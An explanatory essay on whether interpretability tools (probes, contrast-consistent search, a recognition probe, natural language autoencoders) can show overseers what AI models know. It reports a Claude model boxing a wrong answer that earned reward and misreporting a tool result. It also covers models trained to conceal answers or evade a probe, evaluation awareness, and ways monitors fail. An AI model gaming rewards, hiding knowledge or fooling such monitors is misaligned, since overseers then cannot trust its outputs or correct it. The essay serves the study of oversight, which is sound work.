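# Can interpretability tools show overseers what AI systems know?

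## Why overseers might look inside a model, and the case Olah and Anthropic make

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Developers adjust billions of numerical settings in the network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules by hand, and it can then do many things they cannot explain. Some researchers hope that interpretability will help with oversight, the work of judging whether an AI system's answers and actions are good. The overseer may be a human rater, an automated grader or another AI model. The debate is about whether a tool can read some of what a model knows and whether an overseer can rely on the tool when it finds nothing, two questions that people often confuse.

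### The oversight gap

While training Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released in February 2026, Anthropic gave it a problem about the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the answer key gave 48, so 48 earned the higher reward. Anthropic published the model's attempt in its system card, the safety and capability report released with the model. The model worked out 24 several times, complained that it kept writing 48, and ended with a reply that derived 24 and then boxed 48. A grader that compared boxed answers with the key would have given this reply full marks and marked down an honest 24. Stricter marking would not help, because the overseer's own answer key was wrong.

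The model's written reasoning revealed that conflict. The same system card describes a less obvious episode. In a test, a software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Redoing the calculation would not have exposed the false report, because 491 was correct. But just after the model gave that number, patterns associated with deception and false information became active inside it. Anthropic traced the computation and found no intent to deceive. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that earlier result overrode the tool's. An overseer with the tool's log could have caught the false report by comparing the logged result with the one the model reported.

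In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Humans rate the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others lose it and leave a doctored camera showing it in place, and the humans cannot tell the difference. Yet the model could hardly predict the doctored camera's footage without representing somewhere that the camera was doctored. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model represents internally whether or not its outputs state it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the sensors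 at once.

Asking the model runs into a subtler problem. Suppose trainers add a component that answers questions about the vault, and reward it on questions where humans are sure of the answer. The component could score well by translating the model's own picture of events into human terms, or by working out what a human would conclude from the footage and giving that as the answer. The two methods differ only where the footage fools the humans, and there the trainers have no correct answers to train on. If the human raters sometimes err, training even favours the second method, because it copies their errors. An overseer who sees only outputs can score them only against what the overseer can already establish.

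Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals. White-box methods work with the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. A feature is a property that the activations represent, either of the input (such as being in French) or of the model's own processing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious goal of explaining a network's behaviour from its internal parts and activations. Deception here means that a model states or implies something it internally represents as false. This definition leaves out intent, which makes the 491 report a borderline case, since the signs of falsehood appeared only after the model had given the number.

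### Olah's case, as Hubinger recorded it

Chris Olah ran the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote an early account of how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with him. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate" and credited many of the ideas to colleagues.

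Olah ranked auditing first in importance. Before releasing a model, developers would use every tool they have to check what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. This requires tools that find faults reliably, and the Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. Because the second researcher can't see these errors, the game is a fair model of the hard situation in which an overseer has not yet seen the system fail. Anthropic later ran audits of this general kind on language models.

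Olah also wanted overseers to use the tools during training, so that they could reward or penalise how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. An overseer who graded the working in the triangle problem would have had good reason to doubt the answer key. He hoped that understanding models would also change how people build them. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen a structural analysis, they will notice when one is missing.

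The most unusual proposal was "microscope AI", a term that Olah's comment traces to Nick Cammarata. Researchers would train a model to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model itself would never act in the world. Inspection would serve to teach people, rather than to check the model as in auditing. In an example of Olah's that Hubinger gives, Google Translate produces translations, while a microscope would give people access to all the knowledge of language that the system holds implicitly. Olah conceded that systems which act would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most of his hopes elsewhere. Daniel Filan, in a later review under Hubinger's post, suggested the board game Go as a test. Go programs stronger than any human had been public for a couple of years, and players had learned a great deal from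 their moves and win estimates. Filan knew of no Go knowledge that anyone had gained from the programs' internals, though he could not tell whether people had seriously tried. His remark is several years old and does not describe current tools, but it does distinguish learning from a model's outputs, which was already common, from learning by inspection.

All of this assumes that people can understand a large network thoroughly, and Hubinger names that belief as one of Olah's biggest differences from others in AI safety. Olah compared the task to reversing a compiler, which turns readable source code into machine instructions. Reversing the process for a network would produce readable code that might be as enormous as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the network. When a reader asked under the post what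 "faithful" meant, Olah's Clarity colleague Gabriel Goh answered that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. He ruled out approximations. That strictness matters for an auditor, but even Goh's test may be too lenient, because a version that matches the original's accuracy on ordinary inputs could still lack a behaviour that appears once in a million cases, and that behaviour may be the one the auditor is looking for.

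### Limits Olah acknowledged

The case for auditing holds only if the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing can still do a lot of good under that condition, since a model can pick up the wrong goal by accident and make no effort to hide it. But the case does not cover a model that is trying to deceive the tools, which is the kind an overseer has most reason to fear.

Feedback on process carries a different risk. If training rewards a model for what an interpretability tool displays, the model may learn to reason well, or it may only learn to produce activations that look good in the display. Olah and his co-authors gave this warning in an earlier article, and Hubinger repeats it. The SmartVault example has the same problem, with a camera in the role of the interpretability tool.

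Olah expected models to become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are muddled, in his view because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. Stronger models become clearer again, and he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would reverse near human level, as models moved on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he said these concepts would be very useful to anyone who absorbed them, but would take more and more effort to absorb. Hubinger thought that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up.

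Filan found the evidence for the curve thin. He pointed out that researchers can fail to recover a network's concepts even when people would understand them, just as neuroscientists cannot read most human concepts from the wiring of a brain. Research on language models soon partly supported him. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, recalls that when the company began studying these models, some single neurons (the network's basic computing units) made sense immediately, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

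### The hope of listing every feature

The usual explanation for that mixture is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. In 2022 Anthropic researchers produced the effect in tiny networks whose features they had chosen themselves. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, it represented only the two most important. When they were rare, and so seldom occurred together, it represented more of them, with some interference between them.

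The same researchers made the strongest case for interpretability by explaining what an overseer would gain from undoing superposition. An overseer who could list all of a model's features, rather than just a few, could make claims about what is missing as well as what is there. A safety claim such as "this model will never deliberately deceive" is a claim about what is missing. A full list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

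Their aim would be to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a piece of the model's computation. The absence of deception features is the wrong thing to look for, because a model that understands the world will have them. It needs them to follow a story about a swindler, for example.

One way to get such a list is to factor the activations. Take a layer with *m* neurons, record its activations on *d* inputs, and arrange them in a table *H* with *d* rows and *m* columns. If the layer represents *n* features, with *n* larger than *m*, look for two tables such that

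*H* ≈ *A* × *B*,

where *A* has *d* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *n* rows and *m* columns, and most entries of *A* are zero. Each row of *B* is then the pattern across neurons that stands for one feature, and each row of *A* records how strongly every feature is present in one input. The zeros reflect the fact that any given text involves only a few of the things a model can represent. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a factorisation of this kind, later became a standard tool for the job.

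In a real model nobody knows the true features in advance, or how many there are, so a good fit does not show that the list of features is complete. The description must also hold for inputs unlike those in the sample, because a model may misbehave only in those situations. Training a model without superposition avoids the factoring problem, and a simple penalty on the activations achieves this in tiny networks, though it makes them perform worse. The researchers expected every route to be very difficult in large language models. The argument therefore depends on a complete description of the features, which no one had achieved. In 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda questioned whether anyone can prove an absence in this way at all.

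### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's essay set out a more modest goal, which was for Anthropic to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His reason for looking inside is again the oversight gap. Testers can try to detect deceit by talking to a model, but a deceitful model's answers can't be trusted, and he compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted a check, something like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to misuse, and other faults. Finding most problems with high probability is a much lower bar than producing a full list of features, but a clean result would still have to be very reliable, since an overseer could treat it as good evidence that a model is sound.

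The essay also gives a later date. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He does not reconcile the company's goal with his bet, though perhaps the goal concerned the models of the day and the bet concerned far stronger ones. On his own dates, the tools he was confident of might come years after the systems for which they are most needed, and he describes the situation as a race.

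Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Olah thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that estimate, the list covered about 3 per cent at most. It can still be very useful if it includes a relevant feature. But an overseer who finds none has learned little, because the feature could easily be among those not yet found.

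In a footnote, Amodei also departs from the 2019 programme. He wants interpretability to be a check kept independent of training, like an exam the student hasn't seen. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train important models on the tools' outputs, a use Olah had both proposed and warned about. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the tools too often within a single training run, since each change they make in response makes the check a little less independent. The same caution applies to Olah's favoured use, auditing. If a developer keeps discarding models that fail an audit and training new ones until one passes, the process selects for passing the audit, and some models that pass may have faults the tools can't detect.

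## Finding knowledge without labels, and whether contrast-consistent search does it

A full list of a model's features is a long way off, but an overseer judging a single answer may need only the feature that marks a statement as true, if one exists. Researchers usually find a feature by training a probe on labelled examples. For truth, this approach has the SmartVault problem, because human labels can't separate a probe for truth from a probe for what people would conclude.

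Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without using labels. They reasoned that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and that few other features in a model are likely to share this structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations (a weighted sum of their values) that has this structure.

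### How the method works

The researcher starts with yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts are a contrast pair. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations at the end of each. The method does not use the answer the model would have given.

The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters, so the researcher removes the first by normalisation, subtracting the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text.

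A linear probe then turns each normalised list of activations into a score between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ* · *φ*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *φ*(*x*) stands for the normalised activations of text *x*, *θ* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only *θ* and *b* and leaves the model alone. It tries to make two penalties, or losses, as small as possible. With *p*⁺ for the score of the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the score of the "No" text, they are:

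consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all the pairs. Each text in a pair gives an estimate of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and CCS averages the two estimates to get its prediction, ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]. A prediction above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The second score implies a probability of 0.8 for "Yes", so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. The prediction is 0.85. The same calculations for other pairs of scores give the following results.

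| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained on the consistency loss alone could score every text 0.5 and have no loss, despite learning nothing. The confidence loss alone would allow a probe to have no loss by scoring every text 0, which would make a statement and its negation both false. The sum of the two losses penalises both solutions.

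CCS sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer "Yes". Exchanging 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05 but turns a fairly confident "Yes" into a fairly confident "No". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used labels to pick the assignment with the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it lands in is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions in a similar way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

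### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small by current standards, and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The two possible answers were equally common in each dataset, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, calibrated by shifting the cut-off until the model chose each answer half the time. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent and the calibrated answers 67.2. A probe trained with labels, which served as a ceiling, averaged 83.7. CCS beat the calibrated answers by nearly 13 points on T5 but trailed them by about two on RoBERTa.

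A further test came closer to the overseer's problem by pushing the models towards false answers. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a list of absurdly wrong answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA may have represented correct answers that it didn't give, but the researchers were cautious about this interpretation because most of the models hardly reacted to the prefix and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The strangeness of the prompt may therefore have caused the drop. CCS also stayed accurate only when it read the part of UnifiedQA that takes in the text. When it read the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

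The balanced datasets may have helped CCS more than it seems. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when one answer is correct much more often than the other, and an overseer who doesn't know the answers has no sure way to balance a dataset.

Burns and colleagues cared less about the scores than about using such methods on models that know more than people do. Such a model might learn to lie about its behaviour because raters would disapprove of the truth. Their example was an agent trained on the board game Diplomacy, in which players profit from deceiving one another. Its statements would be a poor guide to what it knows, but it might still represent whether it is lying. Training a CCS probe involves no human judgements, so errors in human judgement can't affect it. But Burns and colleagues had not tested CCS on a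 model that was lying. They also noted that CCS works only if the model can work out whether a text is true and does so while reading it. CCS may therefore find nothing because the model didn't evaluate the text's truth, even if it could have.

### Other features that fit

The case for CCS depends on few other features having the structure of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does nothing to ensure this. Take any property that divides the questions into two sets, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Suppose a probe scores 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is then zero for every question, as in the last row of the table. This probe is useless for telling what is true, but its loss is lower than that of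 the sensible probe that scored 0.9 and 0.2.

A second theorem covers probes with less extreme scores. For any probe and any pattern of yes/no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss, after a small correction to the loss for a bias towards low scores. In the worked example, swapping 0.9 and 0.2 flips the answer without changing the loss, and the same can be done for any set of questions.

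The theorems prove that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues say that training need not find them. A linear probe might be unable to express the pattern. Which probe emerges depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and it could be the one that tracks knowledge. CCS is therefore not guaranteed to find knowledge, and only experiments can show what it finds in practice.

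In the first experiment, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On the ordinary prompts, CCS mostly classified the reviews correctly. The added words reduced its accuracy on the reviews to chance, and many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

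*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why the extra word affects CCS, even though both texts in a pair end with the same word and it should cancel out when they are compared. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, for example "positive" together with "Banana". The difference between the two texts then depends partly on the extra word. Normalisation subtracts one average for the whole dataset, which leaves a remainder pointing one way for the "Banana" prompts and the other way for the "Shed" prompts. This remainder fits what CCS searches for as well as truth does, since it takes opposite values in the two texts of each pair.

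Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so crude, but people's opinions are common in real text. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, an opinion the researchers had chosen at random. The probes' predictions matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

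A third version left out the explicit opinion. Alice correctly identified the topic of each text, except that she always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. This result is the most worrying for an overseer, because nothing in the question's text states the opinion that the probe picks up. It is also the least secure, because two other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the right topic, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

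Burns had argued separately that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs will be roughly as consistent as the model's own. Neither side has counted such features in a real model. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, adding more rules of logic to the loss looks unpromising, because the beliefs of a well-simulated character will follow those rules too.

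### How much the logic contributes

Scott Emmons had already questioned whether the loss explained the 2022 results. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (2023), he pointed to two simpler methods that Burns and colleagues had tried. One subtracts the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text in each pair and finds the principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. It reached 97 per cent of the accuracy of CCS, and the other, a related method, reached 98 per cent. On this account, the results come mostly from the contrast pairs, which cancel nearly everything except the truth of the answer.

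The simpler methods are less ignorant of logic than they appear. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two texts of a pair along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance that the principal-component method maximises is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which amounts to confidence. The last term helps when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which amounts to consistency. Emmons credits this derivation to Nora Belrose. It explains why the methods agree so often, and also why "Banana" could win. All of them favour whatever differs most strongly between the two halves of the pairs, and in the 2022 datasets that usually happened to be the right answer.

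### Whether labels would solve it

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains probes on sentences labelled true or false. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the probes did not work on negated versions of the sentences, even when they had been trained on negated sentences too. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France" is probably tracking something other than truth.

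Their other objection would hold even if the probes had passed. Even if models have beliefs, consistency can't identify the feature that represents them, because other properties are consistent too. For example, if most people accept a statement, most people reject its negation. Labels don't solve this problem. The philosophers' follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), notes that training and testing require settled, unambiguous facts, and that many properties coincide with truth on such facts. One likely example is whether most educated people believe the statement. These properties diverge from truth on disputed or unknown questions, for which nobody has labels. This is the SmartVault problem again, and it applies to any probe that its makers can check only on questions they can answer.

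The follow-up proposes that a representation of belief should be coherent as well as accurate, meaning that what it implies about related statements is consistent. Testing for coherence would have exposed the failure on negations, but a coherent simulation of somebody else's beliefs would still pass.

Recent evidence bears on the separate question of whether models have beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it did so well enough that they consider "belief" a useful description. This makes it more reasonable to search for beliefs, but they inferred the beliefs from behaviour, so their result does not help to locate a belief in the activations or to recognise one that the model does not reveal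 in its behaviour.

### Repairs, and a test for concealed answers

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately. It raised the accuracy of CCS on prompts with distracting words from about 0.5 to 0.77, but they concede that it can't distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), a single-author preprint from September 2026, describes a more ambitious attempt based on a police technique. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) applies this technique to multiple-choice questions. For each question that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher takes the activations at the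 end of the correct option and subtracts the average for the wrong options. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a "recognition direction". For a new question, the researcher measures how far each option's activations point in that direction and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises as correct.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. PIR identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. On questions the models could not answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40. Adding the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 19 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for random directions, so that model seems to use the information the probe detects.

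The more useful test for an overseer is whether a method can tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. A developer may train a model to forget something dangerous and want to know whether it has forgotten or merely stopped answering. When Dingeto trained a model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger, PIR still found the right answer with an accuracy of 0.85. When a technique called unlearning removed the knowledge instead, so that no prompt could bring it back, accuracy fell to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. Unlearned knowledge may not be fully erased, since other researchers have recovered some of it with a little further training.

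PIR needs a set of candidate answers, so for open questions Dingeto had to assemble one from the model's own attempts. The method does not cover open-ended reasoning. It also needs some questions whose correct answers the researcher knows, although ten were enough in one test. Comparing options within a question removes a distraction like "Banana", which is the same for every option. It helps less with a simulated character, because a direction for "the option a well-informed person would choose" would fit the known questions as well as one for the correct option. That direction would mislead on questions where the model knows better than any person.

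A blank reading is even harder to interpret, because PIR can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the probe. The probe's readings fell to the level of unknown questions, though the model could still answer when given the trigger. An overseer who saw those readings would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

### Hidden knowledge or badly calibrated outputs

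When a probe does better than a model's answers, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows more than it says. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for a duller explanation. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time and so scored exactly 50 per cent. Yet a labelled probe, tested on kinds of argument it had not seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

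Before a model produces a word, it computes a score for every word it might produce. The difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. The difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but "YES" scored above the cut-off for every conclusion, valid or not. Moving the cut-off, which means adjusting a single number, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by shifting the scores towards "NO". In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the word scores shrank to about 0.01.

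Villuri and colleagues use this comparison as a diagnostic test. If the word scores separate true from false and the answers do not, the outputs are badly calibrated. If only the probe separates them, the knowledge is concealed, meaning that it does not reach the outputs, whether or not anything like intent is involved. If neither does, a linear probe has found nothing to recover. On a puzzle about following directions through a grid, with paths too long for the small model to track, the probe reached only 0.58 and the word scores 0.54. This suggests that the comparison does not falsely indicate hidden knowledge where there is none.

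The same question applies to the 2022 results. The models' own answers averaged 62.8 per cent accuracy before calibration and 67.2 per cent after it. Calibration used only the outputs, and it closed just over half of the gap to CCS, which averaged 71.2 per cent. Poor calibration does not explain the whole gap, though. In one test on the model DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues designed the prompt so that the outputs would carry little information. CCS reached 93.7 per cent in that test, against 71.6 per cent for the calibrated outputs.

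Dingeto's results are similarly mixed. On two models that other researchers had built to hide what they know, PIR told hidden answers from unknown ones with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a black-box detector. Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which the black-box detector could use to identify hidden answers. Combining the two sources worked best, at 0.93 and 0.90, so the activations added some information. They added most when a model gave its wrong answer confidently, because the black-box detector then fell towards chance and PIR did not. Villuri and colleagues did not examine that case. Their models were not trained to hide anything, and the largest had 8 billion parameters.

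## Turning Claude's internal states into readable text

A probe detects only what a researcher has thought to look for, and an overseer may not know what that should be. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations down into features, without choosing a target in advance. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledges that only trained researchers can interpret their complex output. The post introduced a tool that describes activations in English. Olah's idea of auditing models by inspection is now part of the company's safety testing, but an overseer still has to find out whether a description is true.

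### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model they want to study (the target). One copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation from the target and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together the two copies form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

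Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on, so the researchers score a description by how well the reconstructor can use it. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *AR*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, then

reconstruction error = ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. In each round of training, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations and earns more reward the smaller the error. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions of the kind that earned most. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by adjusting its settings to bring its output closer to the originals.

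This procedure fails if it starts from plain copies, because the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on lists written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. NLAs score 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 when training is finished. Even the finished NLAs miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variation, and the score does not measure whether the missing part matters for safety.

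### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an NLA's description can earn its reward by letting the reconstructor pick out the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Such a description works like a shelf mark, which identifies a library book without describing what is in it.

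*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports the objection. They changed only the warm-up descriptions, so that one NLA started out making implausible claims. After training, its claims were still almost entirely implausible, but it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a standard NLA. The plausibility rating of the standard NLA's claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training, so the reconstruction score was not pushing either NLA towards plausible descriptions.

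Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their own NLAs often made things up. Given a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme of a text rather than its details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words). Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The two copies did not seem to have developed a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

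These checks cover claims about the text the target was reading, which an overseer can look up. The valuable claims are about what the target was thinking, and nobody can check those in the same way.

Researchers have started to reduce the number of invented claims in these descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser against the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than a single one, and report that false claims then increased less during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that another model could verify. A short period of training with this reward made checkable claims more accurate, but a long period made the descriptions vague.

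Compute is another limit. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Overseers have to choose which tokens of longer transcripts to examine.

### What the tool found in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples.

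The best-known finding is about whether Claude knows when it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic reports signs that Claude knew it was being evaluated on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to share them for training. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never said it suspected a test.

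To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and had an automated grader look for references to a test in the resulting descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found even one. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. But the researchers call the one-in-50 threshold arbitrary, and the 26 per cent figure doesn't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested. One description that counted for SWE-bench was "Consistent with swebench task format", which might reflect recognition of a famous benchmark more than suspicion of a test.

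Since nobody can observe a model's belief directly, the researchers looked for corroboration by changing things that ought to change it:

- They compared tests with real use. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real coding sessions, the grader flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
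- They added a pattern associated with being tested to Claude's activations, and the measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the pattern lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the measure moves in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that a low reading means little awareness. On a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than Claude stated openly, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside Claude's statement showed no sign of awareness.

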